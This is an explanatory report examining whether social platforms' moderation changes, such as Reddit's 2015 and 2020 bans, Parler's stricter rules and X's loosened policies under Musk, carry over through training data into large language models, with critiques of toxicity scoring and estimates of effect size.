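# How a social platform's moderation choices carry over into AI models trained on its data

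## Platform rules, training data and the claim that links them

Social media platforms such as Reddit, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) set rules about what people may post, and enforce them by deleting posts, banning accounts or making some material harder to find. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, some of which comes from these platforms or from pages that their users share. A platform that changes its rules could therefore plausibly change the models that later learn from it, but this depends on several separate steps, any of which can fail. If they all hold, models might become ruder when a platform loosens its rules, and stricter rules might produce politer models or ones with less information about the people whose posts disappeared.

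### Kinds of moderation

Moderation here means a platform's decisions to delete, restrict, demote or label what users post, and the rules behind those decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act, quoted in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), defines it about as broadly, covering removal, demotion, loss of advertising income and account suspension. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fourteen platforms' practices, divides enforcement into "hard" moderation, which removes posts or accounts, and "soft" moderation, which leaves posts up but adds a warning or limits their reach. The distinction matters for training data because a program that copies web pages can collect only what is still online.

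| Action | What happens to the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The post comes down | Takes text away |
| Account ban | Other users lose access to the account, which can post nothing new | Takes text away |
| Community ban | A whole forum closes | Takes text away |
| Quarantine | The forum stays up behind a warning page that readers must click through | Reduces the audience |
| Demotion | The post stays up but appears in fewer feeds | Reduces the audience |
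| Label | The post stays up with a notice attached | Leaves the text, may put readers off |

In practice the two groups overlap, because people write less when fewer people read them. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, cite a case from outside social media. When the Chinese government blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2005, contributions fell even among users who were not blocked. Demoting posts could likewise reduce how much people write on a platform, even if moderators delete nothing. Deleting a post may not keep it out of a model's training data if someone copied it first.

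### From corpus to chatbot

A corpus is the collection of text on which a model trains. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point in the corpus. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all the tokens $x_t$ in the corpus. Every passage counts in that average, including insults, so the make-up of the corpus could affect the model.

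Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the style that text suggests and has no particular tendency to be polite. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers or people's preferences between answers.

The system prompt and live search also shape what a user of the finished product sees. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation. Live search fetches current web pages or posts while the model is answering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) notes that models "learn from, and now also retrieve from, the open web". If a platform deletes a post today, the post can drop out of live search almost at once, but a model that trained on a copy last year keeps whatever it learned.

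### What a toxicity score measures

Most research on this subject needs a way to count abusive texts by the million, and for a decade the usual tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A program sends it a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

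Researchers have to pick a cut-off to count toxic texts. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) read the toxicity score as a probability and called a text toxic if it scored above 0.5. When they checked the score against their own judgement, agreement was 88 percent on 100 web documents and 80 percent on 100 passages written by a model.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, dispute the reading as a probability. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless, and no real platform looks like that. The difference is large. Suppose that toxic posts make up a share $q$ of some platform, and that the posts otherwise resemble those in the balanced set. By Bayes' rule, a post with score $s$ is then toxic with probability

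$$\frac{s\,q}{s\,q+(1-s)(1-q)}.$$

If 5 percent of posts are toxic, a post that scores 0.5 has a 5 percent chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has only about a 32 percent chance. The number of posts scoring above 0.5 can therefore be used to compare one body of text with another, but it is a poor estimate of how much abuse each contains.

Comparing scores over time can also mislead, because Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49 percent, though the text had not changed. Anyone who scored a platform's posts from before a rule change with one version, and posts from after it with another, could find a large effect caused entirely by the change in the tool.

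The errors also affect some dialects more than others. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, gave Perspective pairs of sentences with the same meaning. "I can't forget you" scored 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" scored 0.24. Neither would cross a cut-off of 0.5, but a harmless line about friends on a porch rose from 0.24 to 0.79 when it was written in African American English with a reclaimed slur (one that the group it targets now uses for itself). Part of the problem probably comes from the people who label the training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

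Because of this bias, a rule change that alters who posts on a platform can change the measured toxicity even when the amount of abuse stays the same. Some developers have also used Perspective to filter their training data, which has removed harmless dialect along with abuse. Researchers often evaluate the resulting model with the same tool, so they do not detect the loss.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Its likely replacements are language models that apply a written policy, and it isn't clear that they do better on the hard cases. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such models on 300 posts containing slurs, some reclaimed and some hostile. None reliably matched the judgments of annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

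### The claim as a counterfactual

Propagation, the carrying-over of a moderation choice into a model, is a difference in behaviour between two models, $M_A$ and $M_B$. $M_A$ is trained on a corpus that contains a platform's text as it would be under rule A, and $M_B$ on one that contains the text as it would be under rule B. The model design, the procedure for collecting and filtering text, the post-training and everything else stay the same. If $T$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the share of answers that score above 0.5, the effect of replacing rule A with rule B is $T(M_B)-T(M_A)$. Two training runs on identical data also differ a little by chance, so a careful experiment repeats each run.

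Both of the rules being compared can involve some moderation, and in practice both do. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of filtering on Twitter, notes that the tweets it starts from had already passed through Twitter's own moderation. Researchers can therefore only hope to measure the effect of a bit more or a bit less moderation.

"Moderation" can also mean enforcing an AI company's rules about what its chatbot will and won't say. WildGuard, one of the systems that Chance and Chang tested, was designed mainly for this job. It identifies whether a user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A company can change such rules overnight, and the chatbot will behave differently although no post on any platform has changed, so this is not propagation. Where one company controls both a platform and a chatbot, as with X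 and Grok, it could loosen both sets of rules in the same month, and the change in the chatbot's behavior would then be weak evidence about training data.

Spelled out, the claim that a moderation choice carries over into a finished product needs four premises:

1. The rule changes the platform's text.
2. The changed text reaches the corpus.
3. The corpus changes the base model.
4. The difference survives post-training.

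Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Banned users may say the same things in another forum on the same site. The developer may have no access to the platform's data, or may filter out exactly the posts that the new rule allows. The change in the data may be too small to affect a model, or post-training may hide its effect.

Steering a model after training may even reverse the effect of its training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but up to a point it also made them easier to steer away from toxicity afterwards, and they ended up less toxic than models trained on cleaner data. A difference therefore "survives" only if it keeps its direction as well as some of its size.

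### How large a dose

Some arithmetic helps to judge whether a rule change could plausibly matter. Let $w$ be the platform's share of the corpus, counted in tokens. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the toxic share of the platform's text in the corpus under each rule, and let $r$ be the toxic share of everything else. Under rule A the toxic share of the whole corpus is $c_A = w\,q_A+(1-w)\,r$, and likewise for rule B. Subtracting one from the other gives

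$$c_B-c_A \approx w\,(q_B-q_A).$$

The change in the corpus's toxic share approximately equals the platform's share of the corpus times the change in the platform's toxic share. This is approximate because it holds $w$ and $r$ fixed. A ban can shrink the platform, and if its share of the corpus goes from $w_A$ to $w_B$, the exact change is $w_A(q_B-q_A)+(w_B-w_A)(q_B-r)$. Banned users who move to another site in the corpus will also change $r$.

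As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose a platform supplies 2 percent of a corpus and a looser rule raises the toxic share of its text from 4 to 6 percent. The corpus's toxic share rises by 0.04 percentage points, or four tokens in every ten thousand. Li and colleagues raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points, so their smallest step was 125 times as large. If the platform supplied 30 percent of the corpus, the same rule change would add 0.6 points, still well below that step. Experiments with such large changes can show that a mechanism exists, but they provide little evidence about whether an ordinary rule change is big enough to trigger it.

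The formula leaves out timing and concentration, which could matter a great deal. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model on text from media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. After only 6,400 documents, the new version gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. In a Good Authority article about the work, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team cautioned that models are more easily influenced by recently added documents. Text that would have little effect within a corpus of trillions of tokens may have much more if it is added last.

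### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

Five searches of the preprint literature found no study that follows one rule change through all four steps, though the searches were not exhaustive and one may exist. They did find studies of single steps. *The Great Ban* (2024) tracks the comments of 16,828 Reddit users before and after the site banned their forums in 2020, but does not extend to models trained on those comments. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) continues a model's pretraining on Reddit text that had failed a toxicity filter, but does not examine a platform rule. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) starts with existing models and examines how further tuning shifts their toxicity.

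A study by Yang and Roberts on government censorship comes closest to tracing the full path from content rules through training data to a model. They compared two sets of word embeddings produced by the same algorithm, one from Chinese-language Wikipedia and one from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia in China that reviews edits before publication. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words near each other when people use them in similar contexts. In the Baidu set, "democracy" and related words were closer to negative words than in the Wikipedia set.

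Yang and Roberts then trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy hardly differed. The best type of classifier was 82.8 percent accurate with Baidu embeddings and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia embeddings. But the classifiers made different mistakes, and the Baidu versions rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did. One Baidu version labelled as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The gap was clear in the simplest classifier but small in the most accurate one, which showed no reliable difference for headlines about elections.

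Yang and Roberts link the text used in training to a visible change in a working tool, which no other study here does with a single pair of corpora. But the two encyclopedias are separate sites that differ in more than censorship. Baidu Baike is 16 times larger, and its editors must register their real names. Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate censorship from the other differences, partly because censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what those people know. Word embeddings are also far simpler than a modern language model, and training a headline classifier is not post-training in the sense used here.

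Both of them returned to the question with five colleagues in the *Nature* paper, which addresses much more of it and uses current kinds of model. The paper, which is also about states, reports six studies, and the team wrote that none of them could definitively prove the claim alone.

A direct test would need text from one platform, written in the same months, under two different moderation rules. A platform normally applies one rule to everyone at a time, so only one of those sets of text exists, and researchers have to estimate the other from what users did before and after a rule change.

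## What users write after a platform bans communities and accounts

The first premise of the claim is that changing a platform's rules changes its text. A ban can do this by deleting existing posts, discouraging users from writing more, and sending some of them to other sites. These effects have different consequences for training data. Deleted posts may survive in someone's copy, but no copy exists of posts that users were discouraged from writing, and posts on another site enter the corpus only if its builders collect text from that site. Most researchers who study bans want to know whether users behave better afterwards, so their figures often combine these effects.

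### Reddit's 2015 bans

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which volunteers run under the site's general rules. In June 2015, under a new policy against harassment, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which had over 150,000 subscribers and was devoted to ridiculing photographs of overweight people. In August it closed r/CoonTown, a violently racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers. The users kept their accounts, so researchers could follow what they wrote next.

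Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, did this with nearly 670 million posts and comments from that year. They first found the 100 words most distinctive of each forum, compared with Reddit as a whole. Raters then read examples of each word in use and kept only those that people mostly used hatefully, which left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. To separate the effect of the ban from anything else that changed on Reddit, the researchers matched the forums' users with similar users elsewhere on the site and applied a method called difference-in-differences. The estimated effect is

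$$(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{banned forums' users}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{comparison users}}.$$

This is right as long as the two groups would have changed by the same amount without a ban.

More users of the banned subreddits than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed used the hateful words at least 80 percent less. Many moved to other subreddits, but the use of hateful words there did not change significantly.

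The 80 percent may overstate how much people changed. The words came from the banned forums, so someone who used them mainly there would use them less once the forum was gone, even if they were no politer elsewhere. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) object in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the 2017 study did not exclude posts inside the banned forums, so the drop could reflect either the loss of a forum or a change in its users. The objection matters less for training data, because later copies of the site lack the text either way.

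But the two forums produced only about 1.5 million of the 670 million posts, or 0.23 percent. Even if all of them were toxic, deleting them would lower the toxic share of Reddit's posts by at most 0.23 percentage points. If Reddit made up 2 percent of a corpus and these posts were of average length, the toxic share of the corpus would fall by less than 0.005 percentage points, or one token in 20,000.

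### The June 2020 ban

Reddit's largest ban came on June 29, 2020, after the George Floyd protests. The site prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 subreddits, again without suspending their users. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) tracks regular users of the 15 most popular banned subreddits for seven months before and seven months after the ban. It compares them with about 17,000 users sampled from three large subreddits that stayed open: r/AskReddit, r/politics and r/worldnews. It counts only comments posted outside the banned subreddits in both periods, so the closures alone could not lower the scores.

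Of the 16,540 affected users who had also commented elsewhere on Reddit, 15.6 percent wrote nothing in the seven months after the ban, compared with about 2 percent of the comparison group. Some of them may have come back under new names. Before the ban, those who left had an average toxicity score of 0.167, compared with 0.147 for those who stayed. The scores came from Detoxify, an open-source classifier that researchers can run on their own computers, so they don't have to rely on a service that may change between batches of comments.

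The average for those who stayed then fell 4.1 percent, to 0.141. *The Great Ban*, an earlier version of the same study, reported a 6.6 percent drop, but it used medians and had no comparison group. If the "before" average includes the users who left, the fall is from 0.150 to 0.141, and about a third of it comes from their departure.

Toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 for about 5 percent of users. Cima and colleagues describe this as an increase of over 70 percent, but that percentage is relative to the group's average score, not each user's own starting score. A user who went from 0.3 to 0.41 would be included, with a rise of just over a third. Users who became more toxic also rarely became more active. Only 16 percent of users increased both their toxicity and their activity, while 38 percent reduced both. A few angry users who post little will barely affect a corpus, because they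 contribute so little of its text.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko came to a different conclusion about leaving. They used 2.1 billion comments, nearly everything in Reddit's public forums in 2020, and compared people who had commented in any of 112 banned forums with everyone else. They found no exodus. Instead, the most active users of the banned forums wrote 10 percent more comments on the rest of Reddit than they otherwise would have. This increase came from users of left-wing forums, and the counts that Cima and colleagues give for individual forums fit that explanation:

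| Users of | Still commenting after the ban | Comments outside the banned forums, as a share of the number before |
|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (left-wing) | 90% | 80% |
| r/The_Donald (pro-Trump) | 76% | 56% |
| r/GenderCritical (trans-exclusionary feminist) | 68% | 56% |
| r/DarkHumorAndMemes | 86% | 55% |
| All 15 banned forums | 84% | 68% |
| Comparison forums | 98% | 72% |

Every group wrote less in the later period, which is normal when researchers select people for being active in the earlier one. Relative to the comparison figure of 72 percent, r/ChapoTrapHouse users wrote more than expected and r/The_Donald users wrote much less. The ban therefore probably changed the political balance of writing on the rest of Reddit, a change that a toxicity score would not detect.

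Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that the affected users' comments outside the banned forums contained about 20 percent fewer slurs. This held when they compared comments within the same thread, so a move to politer discussions doesn't fully explain the drop. It came from right-wing users, who wrote fewer homophobic, transphobic and antisemitic comments. The drop in slurs is compatible with a 4.1 percent fall in toxicity because slurs are rare and the toxicity score also responds to ordinary rudeness.

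Part of the drop in slurs may have come from moderators deleting comments rather than users writing fewer slurs. The comments came from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit that, according to Di Lizia and Shevchenko, saved them two to three months after people wrote them. If moderators deleted slurs faster under the new rule, the archive would lack those comments, and users would seem more polite than they were. The same delay left the archive without anything posted in the banned forums from the second week of April until the ban, because Reddit cut off access before Pushshift had copied it. A model trained on this archive would have missed those eleven weeks of text too.

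Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021), in *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, looked at the banned groups' vocabulary. For each of the same 15 forums they set aside the 10,000 most common words on Reddit, then picked the 100 remaining words most distinctive of the forum. Such words need not be hateful; in a hockey forum, "slapshot" would be one. If $r_b$ and $r_a$ are the shares of a user's words that come from the list in the 60 days before and after the ban, the change is

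$$\frac{r_a-r_b}{r_a+r_b}.$$

A user who goes from three such words per thousand to one scores −0.5, and a user who gives them up entirely scores −1.

After the bans, almost all groups of users used their forum's vocabulary less, except users of r/The_Donald and the most active users of r/ChapoTrapHouse. Users of white supremacist and fascist forums changed most, while users of dark humour forums hardly changed. The 100 most active users of each forum cut back their posting more than a random sample of the others did, but the two groups did not differ consistently in how their vocabulary changed.

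This is weaker evidence than the toxicity figures, because Trujillo and colleagues had no comparison group of unaffected users and left out anyone who stopped commenting. If the finding is right, Reddit text written after the ban contains less of these groups' slang, including terms that no toxicity classifier would flag.

### Parler and Twitter in 2021

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler came back about a month later with stricter rules on hate speech for all users. *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift* (Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh, 2025) compares 17 million posts that 432,000 users wrote between February 2021 and January 2022 with Parler posts from before the shutdown. Because elections and riots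 can make people ruder on any platform, the study used a random sample of English-language tweets as the comparison group.

Researchers scored Parler and Twitter posts with Perspective, set every score below 0.5 to zero and averaged the results by day. Before the shutdown, Parler's average toxicity was 0.106 higher than Twitter's. After Parler returned, its average fell by 0.081 relative to Twitter's (95 percent confidence interval 0.072 to 0.091), which closed about three quarters of the gap. The gap in threat scores narrowed by only about a quarter.

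This effect is much larger than the one on Reddit, but there are more reasons to doubt it. Kumarswamy and colleagues started from a list of 4 million users and found later posts from only 11 percent of them. The rest had deleted their accounts, changed their names, gone private or stopped posting, and the most toxic users may have been less likely to return. The months before the shutdown also included a presidential election and the run-up to the attack, which could have inflamed Parler users more than Twitter users. Kumarswamy and colleagues also attribute one spike in the scores to Jack Smith's appointment as special counsel, but he was appointed in November 2022, ten months after the data end, so at least one large movement in the scores has no good explanation.

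Parler's users also changed which sites they linked to. Links to YouTube fell from 2.5 million to 226,000. Links to Rumble, a video site that leaves up claims about stolen elections, rose from 165,000 to 744,000, even though the later sample contained far fewer posts. A rule change could therefore affect training data through the pages users link to as well as through their posts.

Twitter responded to the same attack by banning 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) found that misinformation circulated less after the bans in a panel of more than 500,000 active users. The study compared followers of the banned accounts with non-followers, before January 6 and after January 12. The number of panel members sharing QAnon conspiracy material dropped from about 650 to about 200 within two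 weeks.

The effects of the bans are hard to separate from those of the attack itself, which may have sobered the banned accounts' followers more than it did other people. Less sharing also doesn't necessarily mean much less text. If ten thousand people stop sharing the same post, a corpus that keeps one copy of each post loses at most one post.

### Where the text goes

Banned users can keep writing elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2015 ban may have worked for Reddit by moving the behaviour to other sites. They cite research by Newell and others on users who left that year for alternatives such as Voat.

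Evidence on what people write after they move to another platform is mixed. Cima and colleagues summarise work by Horta Ribeiro and others, who followed banned Reddit communities to new sites. Most users became much less active there, but some became more toxic and more radical. Mekacher and others found that politically polarised users who moved from Twitter to its smaller rival Gettr were less toxic there, probably because they met fewer opponents. *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) cites a study by Rizzi in which Twitter's rules on hate speech reduced hate on Twitter but had spillover effects on Parler.

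A ban can therefore move text within the web without removing it from every possible corpus. Let $D$ be the number of toxic tokens that the banned users would have written on the platform, and let $m$ be the number they write on a new site as a fraction of $D$. Let $a_P$ and $a_S$ be the shares of the platform's text and of the new site's text that a developer collects. If the banned users write nothing more on the platform, the number of toxic tokens in the corpus changes by

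$$D\,(m\,a_S-a_P).$$

Suppose a ban leads users to write 3 million toxic tokens on a new site instead of 10 million on the platform. A developer who collects half of each site's text gets 1.5 million toxic tokens instead of 5 million. But if the platform restricts copying and the new site doesn't, the developer might collect 10 percent of the platform's text and 90 percent of the new site's. In that case, the ban increases the number of toxic tokens in the corpus from 1 million to 2.7 million.

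These numbers are invented, and none of the studies above measured how much of either site a developer collected. Developers can also exclude the new site, or use lists of banned communities to filter older copies of the platform. Still, a fall in toxicity on one platform doesn't show whether a training corpus became more or less toxic.

### Subjects that disappear along with the insults

If people were equally likely to be rude about every subject, deleting rude posts would change only the tone of a platform. They aren't, and in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz propose a way to measure how much else changes. They simulated stricter moderation on 5 million randomly chosen political tweets from US accounts:

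1. They scored each tweet with Perspective and deleted those above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.8 removed 3 percent of the tweets, and a cut-off of 0.5 removed 10 percent.
2. They used BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, to turn each tweet into an embedding of 768 numbers, which one can picture as a point in space, with tweets of similar meaning close together.
3. They summarised the whole cloud of points, before and after the deletion, by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely and in which directions the points spread.
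4. They calculated the Bhattacharyya distance between the two clouds, treating each as a normal distribution.

With $\Sigma=\tfrac12(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)$, that distance is

$$\tfrac18(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\,\det\Sigma_2}}.$$

The first term grows when the centre of the cloud moves, and the second when its spread or shape changes. If nothing changes, the distance is zero. (The paper prints the formula without the logarithm, which would put two identical clouds at a distance of one half.)

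Deleting tweets at random left the distance near zero, while deleting those that scored above 0.8 raised it to about 0.07. (The paper's text gives 0.7, but its graphs show a tenth of that.) Habibi and colleagues also used a program to sort the tweets into 67 topics and deleted whole topics at random. They had to delete four topics, containing 6 percent of all tweets, to move the cloud as far as deleting the most toxic 3 percent had. To set a rough upper limit, they deleted the tweets furthest from the centre, which moved the cloud about five times as far as deleting the same number of toxic tweets.

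About 96 percent of the change came from the second term of the formula. The cloud shrank, which means toxic tweets tended to be unusual. Tweets that insulted politicians were the most likely to be removed, but tweets about racism, Donald Trump and the Black Lives Matter movement were also heavily affected. Perspective's bias against African American English may explain some of this. The paper also cites Lee and others, who found that both human moderators and software silence people who describe their own encounters with racism.

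Embeddings reflect tone as well as subject, so the distance might come only from the missing swear words. To check, Habibi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite every tweet that scored above 0.5 for toxicity in politer language. The average toxicity of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and replacing them moved the cloud less than deleting them did. Deletion had therefore removed some content that politer wording could have kept. Rewriting had little advantage for the most toxic tweets, because many of them contain only an insult. In a second check, the researchers removed from the embeddings the ten directions that best captured the difference between toxic tweets and their rewritten versions. Deleting toxic tweets still moved the cloud substantially, though somewhat less than before.

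Rewriting preserves less of a tweet's meaning than the similarity scores suggest. The embeddings of a tweet and its rewritten version had an average similarity of 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but embeddings of quite different tweets can also be similar because all tweets have a lot in common. In one published example, a tweet that called the Prophet Muhammad a murderer was rewritten to say that people had described him "in various ways", which is politer but removes the accusation. Another rewritten tweet no longer attacks Jews but keeps a pro-Hitler hashtag. A corpus of such tweets would be less toxic but also a less accurate record of what people said.

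The simulation covers only deletion, not how users would react to the stricter rule. McRae studied how users reacted to a real rule. In July 2022 Google announced that apps in its Play Store must have robust systems for removing violent threats and misinformation about sensitive events such as elections. The rule affected Gettr and Truth Social, two networks popular with the American right, but not their competitor Gab, which Google had already excluded. McRae followed 62,000 users and 28 million posts on the three networks until the end of 2024, and compared users with more and less threatening histories on the affected networks and on Gab. Threatening content on the affected networks fell by 40 to 60 percent of its earlier average for each standard deviation increase in how threatening a user's earlier posts had been.

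Lawful political posts also became rarer. People who used to write about election fraud, vaccines or the January 6 attack did so significantly less after the rule changed. McRae looked for signs that users were censoring themselves, or that people who left Gettr were making their threats on Gab instead, and found neither. Deletion by the networks is therefore the most likely explanation, although McRae inferred it from the pattern of posts and did not observe moderators deleting them.

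## What a platform's text becomes when its rules are loosened

Loosening a platform's rules should bring back some of the text that stricter rules removed. The best-documented case is Twitter, which Elon Musk bought on October 27, 2022, after promising fewer restrictions, and later renamed X. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules in January 2025. In both cases, outside researchers counted more hateful posts, and the company replied that users weren't seeing more of them. Both claims can be true, but the researchers' counts matter more for training data because a corpus consists of posts, not views of them.

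### What changed at Twitter

Two reviews cover most of the changes. *Two years after the takeover* (2024), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, compares archived versions of the rules. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) compares the changes with the available data on hate speech.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | The policy on COVID-19 misinformation ends, and most suspended accounts return |
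| April 2023 | State-run media accounts regain full reach, public labels appear on posts with limited reach, and the ban on misgendering transgender people ends |
| Later in 2023 | Rules against false claims about election results, wars and disasters end |
| September 2023 | Limits on reach extend from single posts to whole accounts |
| October 2023 | New rules on violent speech take effect |
| November 2025 | New rules on elections and censuses take effect |

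X changed its penalties more than its definitions of prohibited content. HIIG found that X still prohibits attacks on people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. But X now responds to most violations by limiting a post's reach, for example by leaving it out of search results and recommendations. Twitter called this policy "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach", and said it would still remove illegal content and suspend "bad actors". The labels on restricted tweets date from April 17, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter will start labeling tweets that have been restricted for hateful speech* (2023), but Twitter had already been limiting the reach of some posts for years.

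X tightened at least one rule, extending its child abuse policy to cover physical as well as sexual abuse. Observers disagree about whether it loosened or tightened its rules on violent speech. HIIG says the rules became broader, covering all threats of physical harm and not just serious ones. Global Voices, citing the same archive of policy texts, reports that X narrowed the rules and softened the penalties on October 25, 2023. Magalhães, Keller and Gorwa (2025), in *The Great Sysop*, argue from a dataset of over 1,500 events that X repurposed moderation to enforce Musk's own ideology. If they are right, X's text may have changed politically as well as in tone.

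Stray reports that X's suspensions for hate speech fell from 104,565 accounts in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024. But total suspensions rose to 5.3 million in the first half of 2024, mostly because of action against child abuse, according to TheWrap's *X Under Musk*. In 2023 a campaign group reported 300 hateful posts to X, and 86 percent were still up a week later. A program copying the site that week could have collected most of those posts, though a single test after Musk's purchase of the site can't show whether moderation had changed.

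The amnesty for suspended accounts could also have added text at once, because a reinstated account usually comes back with its old posts.

### Counting hateful posts

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of hateful tweets in its sample rose sharply after Musk bought Twitter, while the number containing the ordinary word "thing" stayed about level. To identify hateful tweets, the researchers first built a list of words used in hate forums on Reddit. Three raters scored each word from 0 (not hateful) to 2 (always hateful), and the researchers kept words with a combined score of at least 4. They then checked how people used these words on Twitter and narrowed the list to 49. For each day of 2022, they collected all tweets containing a listed word from five random five-minute windows. They kept tweets with a Perspective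 toxicity score above 0.7 and dropped sexually explicit ones, which were often pornography, leaving 4,437 for the year.

The team also followed 195 users who had posted a hateful tweet in October or November. The hateful share of these users' tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase, but this exaggerates how much individuals changed. The team chose users who had posted a hateful tweet during one of the sampled moments, so a day with many hateful tweets supplied many of the users, all of whom had posted hate that day.

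Another weakness of searching for old tweets is that it finds only those still online. Moderators had months to delete tweets from early 2022 but much less time to delete those from November, so some of the rise may come from deletions that hadn't happened yet. A corpus collected at that time would have had the same imbalance.

*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from January 2022 to June 9, 2023. It uses nearly the same method but leaves out a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, because users often aimed it at people outside that group. Of 100 posts that passed the filter, 91 were hateful, compared with 44 of 100 before filtering. For comparison, the researchers also collected posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell".

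| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Comparison posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Hateful posts per 10,000 comparison posts | 1.3 | 1.8 | +38% |
| Likes per hateful post | 2.4 | 2.7 | +13% |
| Likes per comparison post | 9.3 | 10.0 | +7% |

The third row, calculated here from the first two, is the most relevant to a training corpus because the effect on a model depends on the share of hateful text as well as the amount.

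The rise lasted until at least May 2023. Stray writes that hateful posting then collapsed in the summer, but the data end on June 9, so they cover at most a few weeks of decline.

Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the increase is uncertain. Hateful posts began to increase shortly before the purchase, perhaps because users expected looser rules. American midterm elections followed the purchase within two weeks. The largest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light beer over an advertisement with a transgender influencer. Without the peak week, the increase is 44 percent. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most proportionally, from 115 to 418 a week, while racist ones rose from 579 to 822 and homophobic ones from 1,310 to 1,737. X dropped its ban on misgendering in the same month as the boycott, so these data can't separate their effects.

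The measured change is tiny relative to the size of the platform. Suppose X supplied 2 percent of a corpus and hateful posts were as long as others. An increase from 1.3 to 1.8 hateful posts per 10,000 would add about one hateful token per million to the corpus. That estimate is too high for the posts the search can detect, since most ordinary posts contain none of the three comparison words. But the search misses insults without a listed slur, coded language, and the 69 percent of X's posts that aren't in English, so the true change in abusive text could be many times larger.

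In *X-posing Free Speech*, Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024) collected every English tweet, excluding retweets, that contained any of 32 slurs and was posted between a month before the purchase and a month after it. They found just over a million, and a classifier labeled 288,566 of them hateful. That is about 32,000 a week, roughly ten times the estimate by Hickey and colleagues, who used a different search.

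Arun and colleagues report that tweets containing the slurs increased by 32.8 percent, but their daily averages rose only 9 percent, from 15,337 before the purchase to 16,658 after. The 9 percent figure is probably the better measure of overall volume because the daily averages match the total number of tweets collected. The larger figure may be an average across slurs, in which a rare word counts as much as a common one. Without a comparison sample, a 9 percent rise is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in activity.

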